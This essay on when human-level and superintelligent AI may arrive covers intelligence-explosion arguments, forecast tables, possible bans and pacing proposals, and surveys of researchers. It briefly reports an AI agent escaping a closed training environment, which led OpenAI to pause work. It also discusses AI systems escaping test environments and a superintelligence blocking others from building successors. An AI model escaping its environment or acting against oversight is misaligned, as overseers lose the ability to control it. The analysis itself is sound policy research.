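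- *More research effort produces better AI.* Davidson considers this link a bit stronger, because some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier.

If AI did not cause the acceleration, and neither hiring nor the computing power for experiments sped up, then research effort must have produced more progress than skeptics thought, which strengthens the last link. Davidson concludes that an explosion is now more likely but that it "could still go either way", and gives no new figure for *r*. Because *r* has to hold over many doublings, one company's experience over a short period can't settle its value.

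### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the idea that an intelligence explosion would follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. For example, a 1960 model of population growth implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

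One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easy to catch go first. The difficulty comes from the fish that remain, so it doesn't go away when machines do the fishing instead of people.

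But the returns condition already accounts for this, because *r* measures how much harder ideas get to find. Thorstad's other example, Moore's law, even suggests a high return. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is about four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort.

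Returns to research are much lower in other fields. If a 5.5% yearly rise in research effort produces the steady American growth of 2% per person, the return is only about 0.4. An explosion is plausible if returns in AI software resemble those in chips, but not if they resemble those in the economy as a whole. The direct estimates for software fall between the two and are too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

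Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If researchers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest, and that abundant AI labor could design far better experiments. Their allowance for slow experiments is a guess, so they haven't shown that bottlenecks will be mild. But even a tenfold speed-up would matter a great deal over the long run. If human researchers at their usual pace would take 100 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to ten. If only half of the work could go faster, it would take about 50.

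The objection about measurement is harder to answer. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad notes that exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. If intelligence improves in the same way, even exponential growth in hardware and software wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

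But whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. In chess, a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Linear gains in rating were enough to take chess programs past every human player. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is probably another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. To avoid this problem, he suggests replacing "intelligence" with a particular ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. If better programmers build systems that program better still, programming ability could explode without anyone having to define intelligence. But superintelligence requires more than programming, so other abilities would have to improve too.

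Thorstad is most convincing against Chalmers's direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers points out that the relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance. As Thorstad says, this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. Yudkowsky has somewhat better evidence from human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later gains in intelligence don't seem to have been exponentially harder. He admits that this is a great simplification.

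Thorstad argues against a much faster process than the long-run claim requires. He thinks even intelligence that doubled every two years would often be too slow to count as an explosion, because a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. If human-level AI arrived in 2100, that pace would easily be fast enough to reach superintelligence by 2146. Growth of 16% a year would also produce a thousandfold increase in those 46 years. At 2% a year, the same increase would take almost 350 years, so the claim does require progress much faster than ordinary economic growth, but far slower than an explosion.

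### How many years to add

AI researchers have mostly doubted that superintelligence would follow human-level AI almost immediately. In the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, cited in an earlier version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), the median answer was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. If that reflects a constant yearly chance, the median gap is about 13 years. However, more than half of the respondents gave a weakened form of the intelligence explosion argument a chance above 40%. These answers are ten years old, though preliminary results from a 2022 survey were similar.

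Academics who wrote about the argument at length were also divided. Chalmers counted the 26 commentaries on his paper in the 2012 symposium and found that about 15 endorsed an intelligence explosion or were sympathetic to the idea, while about ten were skeptical. He was disappointed that no commentary focused on the proportionality thesis. The contributors weren't a random sample, so the count is weak evidence of academic opinion in general.

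The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence could be short even if the feedback loop is weak, because the loop can start before AI reaches human level. AI systems already do part of the research that improves them. By the time one system could do *every* intellectual task, others might have been far better than people at AI research for years.

The table shows how much the gap affects the forecast. It uses the constant hazard rate of about 1.5% a year that gives human-level AI a 95% chance of arriving by 2226, and it assumes that superintelligence always follows after a fixed number of years.

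| Gap after human-level AI | Superintelligence by 2086 | By 2146 | By 2226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 83% | 95% |
| 2 years | 58% | 83% | 95% |
| 30 years | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 100 years | 0% | 26% | 78% |

People mostly argue about whether the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would be two years or 30. The longer gap makes superintelligence by 2146 only nine percentage points less likely, but it cuts the chance of superintelligence by 2086 by more than a third. Superintelligence would be unlikely by 2146 on this timeline only if the gap were longer than about 74 years or if intelligence far above human level were impossible.

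### Whether there is a low ceiling

If the gap is 30 years, superintelligence remains more likely than not by 2146 only if we give at least a 68% chance that it is possible at all. McDermott saw little reason to think it is possible. People might be near the upper limit of intelligence, or on a local peak with no easy path to anything higher.

Chalmers finds it hard to believe that evolution has already come close to the best possible mind, when it has only just produced a species with civilization. Human brains also have to fit through a birth canal and run on 20 watts, and AI systems don't have these restrictions. These arguments make it unlikely, but not impossible, that the limit of intelligence is just above the human level.

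Chalmers's other reply works even if the ceiling is low. He says that a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice, even if none of its individual thoughts were beyond a human. Matching 300 geniuses at that speed would take computing power equivalent to about 47 billion brains.

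A more modest system would still exceed any human institution. A million copies of a human-level AI, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would do as much thinking as 100 million people. Running them would be expensive but would require no new physics. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a brain, they would need about 100 million chips like Nvidia's H100, which would draw 70 gigawatts, about 2% of the world's electricity.

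Speed and numbers would help less if the problems got much harder. Yudkowsky describes a possible world where the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one would. Life goes on much as before for centuries. In that world the return on research would be far below 1, which is unlikely but not ruled out by the estimates for AI software.

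Whether a million fast copies would count as a superintelligence depends on the definition. They would probably meet DeepMind's, which uses large organizations as the standard of comparison. They wouldn't strictly meet Chalmers's, because he doesn't count greater speed as greater intelligence. They might also not meet Bostrom's, which covers even novel writing, because a million copies of a good novelist could write many good novels but might never write a great one.

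## What could prevent or postpone it

Most of the forecasts so far assume that people will keep trying to build AI and will stay able to, and some forecasters say so explicitly. In its question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the 2023 survey asked researchers to suppose that science continues without major disruption, and Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who forecast much earlier dates, explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that those dates apply only if developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

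The long-run claim, that AI will probably arrive, has no such clause, so anyone who makes it also has to estimate the odds of everything that clause excludes.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. If AI is too hard for people to build, that isn't a defeater, because they never had the capacity. He sorts defeaters into two kinds. *Situational* defeaters are disasters and shortages of resources such as energy. *Motivational* defeaters are disinclination, where people don't want to build AI, and active prevention, where somebody stops them by legal, financial or military means. He considers motivational defeaters more likely, though he thinks it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

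For a claim with dates attached, it also matters how long a defeater lasts.

### Small risks and long delays

If AI research has a 0.1% chance of permanently ending each year, the chance that it ends within 200 years is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. At 0.3% a year, the chance is 45%.

These figures overstate the damage to the forecast, because a stop prevents human-level AI only if it comes first. Let *h* be the yearly chance of human-level AI and *s* the yearly chance of a permanent stop. The chance that AI arrives within *t* years is approximately:

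P = *h*/(*h* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*h* + *s*)*t*))

The fraction is the chance that AI comes before the stop, however long that takes. The rest of the formula is the chance that either AI or the stop has happened by year *t*. The table uses a constant rate of 1.5% a year for AI, which makes AI 95% likely by 2226 if nothing interferes.

| What interferes | By 2086 | By 2146 | By 2226 |
|---|---|---|---|
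| Nothing | 59% | 83% | 95% |
| A 30-year halt, starting now | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| A 100-year halt, starting now | 0% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.1% yearly chance of a permanent stop | 58% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3% yearly chance of a permanent stop | 55% | 74% | 81% |
| 1% yearly chance of a permanent stop | 46% | 57% | 59% |

A worldwide halt from tomorrow until 2056 would lower the 200-year forecast by only three percentage points, while a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of a permanent stop would lower it by five. But the halt would lower the forecast for 2086 by much more than the yearly risk would.

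The possibility of a permanent stop most weakens the claim that human-level AI is "almost certain" by 2226. If the yearly chance of a permanent stop is 0.3%, human-level AI can be 95% likely only if its own yearly chance is at least 5.7%, which would make it more likely than not within 13 years. So someone who expects a long wait can't also be nearly certain that human-level AI will arrive, unless they think a permanent stop is much less likely than 0.3% a year.

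### Disasters

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Such catastrophes include human extinction and a collapse from which civilization never recovers. But he put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at one in ten, and most of that danger would come from AI that was already very capable. Excluding the AI risk leaves about a 7% chance per century, or 14% over two centuries.

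Other forecasters give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 1% for extinction from any cause. If we leave out extinction caused by AI and extend the same yearly risks to 200 years, the chance is about 8% for the experts and about 2% for the superforecasters.

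These figures are all guesses, and the tournament's two groups disagreed almost as much after months of debate as they had at the start. But even Ord's figure implies a yearly risk below 0.1%, so something else, such as a permanent ban, would have to explain the lower rows of the table.

Disasters short of extinction are more likely. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave 20%. History suggests that most such catastrophes would delay AI rather than prevent it. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population from 1347 onward, and about a century later Europeans were printing books with movable type. West Germany and Japan regained their prewar output within about ten years of losing the Second World War.

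William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilization would probably recover even if 99% of people died. The survivors would still have libraries, ruins to study, and crops that took farmers thousands of years to breed. He worries that people have already burned much of the easily reached coal, which could make a second industrial revolution harder.

Civilization could recover from a collapse too slowly to reach human-level and superintelligent AI by 2226, when the forecast ends. About 260 years passed between the early industrial revolution and the AI of 2026. If a collapse threw people back to the technology of 1760 and they advanced twice as fast as before, they would need 130 years to return to the level of 2026.

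A smaller disaster could slow AI without stopping the rest of science. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and a war there could delay progress in AI for years. That would matter for predictions about the 2030s but hardly at all for predictions about 2226.

### The proposals of 2026

In 2010, a deliberate halt was a hypothetical obstacle to human-level AI. By late 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for limits on their own work. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

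Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

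The table would not show such a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Chalmers heard the same argument years earlier from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the American government wouldn't prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get it first.

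The argument is weaker if both sides can check what the other is doing. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project also known as Plan A, recommends an approach based on this idea but doesn't predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China declare their computing facilities and pause new training runs while they negotiate, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. On the 1.5% timeline, a ten-year halt would lower the chance of human-level AI by 2086 from 59% to 53%, and by 2226 from 95% to 94%.

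Even a ten-year delay may not be politically feasible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the United States as if the president could simply give orders. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls the budget, courts would hear the owners' claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. These constraints are a good reason to doubt the schedule, though governments have moved quickly when frightened enough.

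In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal doesn't specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

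It does suggest a measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that perplexity doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its systems kept getting more capable.

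Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If companies and governments took that literally and adequate safeguards never came, human-level AI could exist for a century without superintelligence. The 2146 part of the long-run claim is therefore more vulnerable to this kind of limit than the 2226 part.

There is some evidence that companies will slow their own work even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf expects any new technology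 to develop in whatever way is profitable unless regulation changes what is profitable, and concludes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

Members of Congress have started to write such rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models:

- *The SAFE AI Act* would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let a federal agency require companies to set and keep "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing new models.
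- *The MONITOR Act* would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- *The FRONTIER Act* would set no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues think the first proposal could effectively ban fully automated AI research. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Most of the act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three proposals has become law.

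A law like this could slow AI a great deal without explicitly banning it. For example, if regulators limited capability growth to 2% a year, a thousandfold improvement would take almost 350 years. No one has proposed a limit anywhere near that low, and a future Congress could raise it.

### Whether a ban could last a century

The best argument that a ban could last is that inspectors would have few places to watch. Training the largest models takes enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, and the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can make.

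This advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper. If a forbidden training run costs $1 billion today and effective compute per dollar grows by a fraction *g* each year, the same run will cost $1 billion/(1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute per dollar | Cost after 30 years | After 60 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $410 million | $170 million | $52 million |
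| 7% | $130 million | $17 million | $1.2 million |
| 20% | $4.2 million | $18,000 | $12 |

Even if progress slowed to 7% a year, far below its recent pace, enforcing a ban would at first require monitoring a few giant data centers but eventually every company with a million dollars. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to approach the capabilities of today's best models and become widely available.

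A government could also ban better chips and better algorithms. That would keep the cost near or above the top row, but it would mean giving up faster computers for medicine, weather forecasting and everything else. Better algorithms are harder to stop than better chips because a few people can find them without a factory. *AI 2040* also considers a permanent pause but rejects it because the pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and secret projects could grow more dangerous the longer it lasted.

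The risk that a worldwide ban collapses also compounds each year. To have an even chance of lasting a century, the ban needs a yearly risk of collapse below 0.7%. At 2% a year, its chance of lasting that long is 13%. If a ban with that 2% risk started today and allowed no progress while it held, human-level AI would still have a 28% chance of arriving by 2086, 61% by 2146 and 86% by 2226 on the same timeline. The later figures may be too low, because developers would have much cheaper computers by the time a long ban ended.

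Human reproductive cloning is the most encouraging precedent for people who want a ban on advanced AI. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and Chinese researchers reported cloned monkeys in 2018. Yet nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born, even though the United States has no federal law against it and the United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration.

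But cloning people is dangerous to the child and offers almost nothing that parents can't get in other ways. Rules against something few people want are easy to keep. AI promises profits to companies and power to states, so its closer relatives are probably weapons and other useful technologies, where the record is mixed:

- *Recombinant DNA.* In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined genes from different species. They worked out safety rules at a conference the next year and went back to work. This resembles pacing more than a ban.
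- *Edited babies.* At an international summit in 2015, scientists called it irresponsible to use gene editing to make babies. He Jiankui announced the first ones three years later.
- *Biological weapons.* The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and ran a huge secret program for almost two more decades.
- *Nuclear weapons.* President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026.

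The history of nuclear weapons shows that inspections and pressure can slow the spread of a powerful technology for generations. But the nuclear powers never gave up their weapons, and preventing human-level AI would require restraint from everyone. Computing has also become cheaper, while making weapons-grade uranium is still expensive.

A single government can maintain a restriction for a very long time. Japan's rulers cut off most contact with foreigners in the 1630s and kept that policy for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. A worldwide ban on AI would have no outsiders to break it, but every major power would have to stay committed through perhaps 25 changes of national leadership in a century. This is possible, and a terrible accident caused by AI would make it much more likely. Without such an accident, a 30-year halt seems far easier to imagine than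 a 200-year one.

### Losing interest

People may also stop voluntarily. By the 2040s, specialized AI systems might design drugs, drive trucks and write software so well that nobody sees much reason to pay for a general system, especially if only general systems escape from their test environments. Moon landings are a precedent. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in 1972, and for the next half century governments that could have sent more people spent the money on other things.

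Unlike Moon landings, though, AI has paying customers. Employers would like to save the wages they pay for jobs that machines can't yet do, so the motive to extend AI grows with the size of the economy. Chalmers also thinks that a policy of building only limited AI would probably be unstable in the long run, because somebody would eventually make a system with abilities like ours, if only by emulating a brain.

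People who wanted only specialized AI could still build human-level AI by accident, under one definition. The HLMI question refers to "unaided machines", in the plural, so one machine doesn't have to do every task. Thousands of specialized systems, each built because it was profitable, would be enough. Loss of interest in general AI is therefore more likely to prevent a single general system, or superintelligence, than to prevent HLMI.

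Chalmers suggests that AI more intelligent than people might also decline to create successors, either because its designers made it that way or because it concluded that successors would be against its interests. It might be able to stop others from building them too. Someone who expects superintelligence could reply that a single system that badly wants a successor would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if that system is the first of its kind, but thinks that any earlier systems may be able to keep it under control.

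## What researchers and forecasters expect, and how such forecasts have fared

Anyone forecasting when human-level AI will arrive has to weigh growing computing power, missing ideas and possible delays. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about when they expect it. Other groups have put similar questions to panels of experts and to people with good records of predicting world events. None of these people can know the answer, but some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

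### The surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and about 15% took part. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting only people with strong views by paying respondents and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than other respondents did. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

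Grace and colleagues compare the results with those of two earlier surveys that used nearly identical questions. The pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by the years shown below.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after the 2022 survey, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the same periods, the FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. No obvious event between 2016 and 2022 should have delayed the automation of all jobs by 28 years, so much of that change probably came from who answered and how they read the question.

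The surveys also asked researchers how far their own areas had come, which provides a third estimate. Extending the 2023 answers at a constant pace gives a median projection of 19 years to human level. That is close to the same survey's 24 years for HLMI and far below its 93 years for FAOL.

### How the wording moves the date

The difference between "tasks" and "occupations" isn't the only wording effect. Half of the respondents named the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half received a set of years and gave a probability for each. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median raw answers from 2023:

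| Milestone | People who named years | People who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, so they should have held the same views on average. Yet the typical person in one group thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical person in the other group thought it would take 40 years to reach even odds. Perhaps people who see a list that ends at 40 years take it as a hint about which answers are sensible, or perhaps writing "30%" feels more cautious than committing to a year. Combining the two groups in the published medians is reasonable, but it makes 2047 a compromise between two dates about 17 years apart.

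### From thousands of answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three points on a timeline. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data, pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, and took the median probability for each year instead of the average.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
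| HLMI answers, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL answers, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both sets of answers, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's 50% date for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The average of researchers' forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) doesn't reach 80% until 2843, which matters for the claim that human-level AI is almost certain by 2226. Suppose three out of four researchers are sure that full automation will exist by then and the fourth is sure it won't. The average is 75%, but the median is 100%. The real answers have a somewhat similar pattern. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people near 0% and another near 100%. The skeptics' answers hold the average down even for distant dates, but the median doesn't reflect their view once they are in the minority.

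The choice between the median and the average determines whether the surveyed researchers consider the full automation of labor likely enough to support the 200-year claim. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. For a forecast that many people will rely on, the average seems safer, because a quarter of the field might be right. The choice matters much less on the HLMI question, since even the average passes 80% by 2110.

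These late dates also depend on the curves, because nobody in the second group gave a probability for any year after 2073. People in the first group could name any year, and a few named years so distant that the average time until a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, although the median was 70. The fitted curves can also misrepresent a person's view of the distant future. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski's more flexible curves avoid such errors, though they hardly changed the pooled result.

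Opinions vary widely around each of these medians. In the combined data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation at 1% to 60% by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. Among those who named years for FAOL, about 15% thought it would take at least 200 years to reach a 50% chance, which is at or beyond the longest of the three horizons.

AI Impacts itself calls the researchers' answers rough estimates. Researchers know a lot about AI, but most specialize in one area, and they don't need to be good at forecasting to publish papers.

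### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to combine both kinds of expertise in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, and superforecasters answer the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers.

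The experts' 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists comes from the eighth survey, in April and May 2026. If they do agree, the median forecast gives a 25% chance of its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives the overall chance:

- 20% by 2039
- 40% by 2050
- 60% by 2065
- 80% by 2100

On these figures, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, not 2050. This date is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance by 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

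The question is about a future vote on whether AGI exists. A majority of panelists might not agree that it does until some years after the first such system is built, if the system is expensive to test or its developer keeps it private. Few panelists will have checked every occupation, so a majority could also agree too early if they are impressed by a system that still fails at a fifth of an accountant's work, twice as much as the definition allows.

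An earlier LEAP question caused more serious confusion. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, should also have answered 23%. The institute later corrected its wording. The 2026 question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that the share of panelists will exceed 50%.

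Some other groups give earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares several groups' forecasts. As of February 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition of AGI gave a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group with excellent forecasting records and a strong interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030.

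Some of the disagreement comes from timing, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released. Selection probably accounts for some of the rest. People who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus tend to be unusually interested in it, often because they expect a lot from it. The Metaculus definition is also awkward, because it requires general robotic skills, which are behind the rest of AI, but doesn't test whether a system can carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea.

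Even the Metaculus forecast sometimes moves later. Over the year to February 2026, its dates for a 25% and a 50% chance both slipped by two years.

### People who expect a long wait, and people who don't

Individual forecasts vary even more. In 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked ten technologists and thinkers when computers would be as capable as the brain (*Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*). The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought it could take 20 to 50 years before machines read and reason about new situations as fluently as people do. Hanson said within about a century if people achieve brain emulation, and two to four centuries if they don't.

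The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to when machines would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". He expected that to take "well over 100 years", and maybe many hundred. He thought dog-level machines might take 50 to 100 years. A machine could do every job without anyone recognizing it as conscious, so his forecast is compatible with human-level AI, as defined by tasks, arriving much sooner.

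Brooks has stayed skeptical. In 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every January. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive in 2048. He also predicted that he would not live to see a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does.

Some skeptics decline to name a date. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They reject treating it as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as people slowly learn to use it. This is mainly a forecast about use, so someone could accept it and still think a laboratory will build human-level AI by 2040.

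The heads of AI laboratories are at the other extreme. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to a November report on the news site Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%. By this he means an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, which is a lower bar. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

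These people have seen systems that the public hasn't, which is an advantage. They also use such predictions to raise money and recruit staff, and people who expected AGI to take a century would be less likely to found a company to build it.

### Sixty years of forecasts that came too early

Pioneers of AI were badly wrong about the pace of progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and 61 years later they still can't.

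Simon was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. The computer scientist Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American researchers in 1973. Few of them expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within ten years, and the rest were divided fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Most of these forecasts failed, since the 20-year and 50-year dates have both passed, but the roughly one third of researchers who chose more than 50 years may still be right.

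For a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether that was in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

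One explanation for the cluster is that 20 years is soon enough to be exciting but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs nobody can yet describe. When AI researchers in the 2023 survey named a year for HLMI, their median answer was also 20 years away. That forecast could still be right, but its fit with this pattern is a reason not to treat it as a measurement.

The record of failures is also one-sided because, as long as human-level AI doesn't exist, a forecast of its arrival can fail only by being too early. Simon's 20-year forecast failed in 1985. Brooks's forecast will fail if human-level AI arrives before 2117, but it can't be confirmed until then. A list of settled predictions would therefore contain only overoptimistic ones, even if the pessimists had been just as wrong.

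### Eighteen months of forecasts that came too late

Forecasts of particular abilities avoid this problem, because AI can reach an ability earlier or later than forecast. Recent errors in these forecasts have mostly been underestimates of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups, and Todd's own, with what happened over the previous 18 months. Todd is a founder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

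He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18 months.

Mathematics is the clearest case. AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on a par with a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

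Other forecasters had been only slightly closer. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

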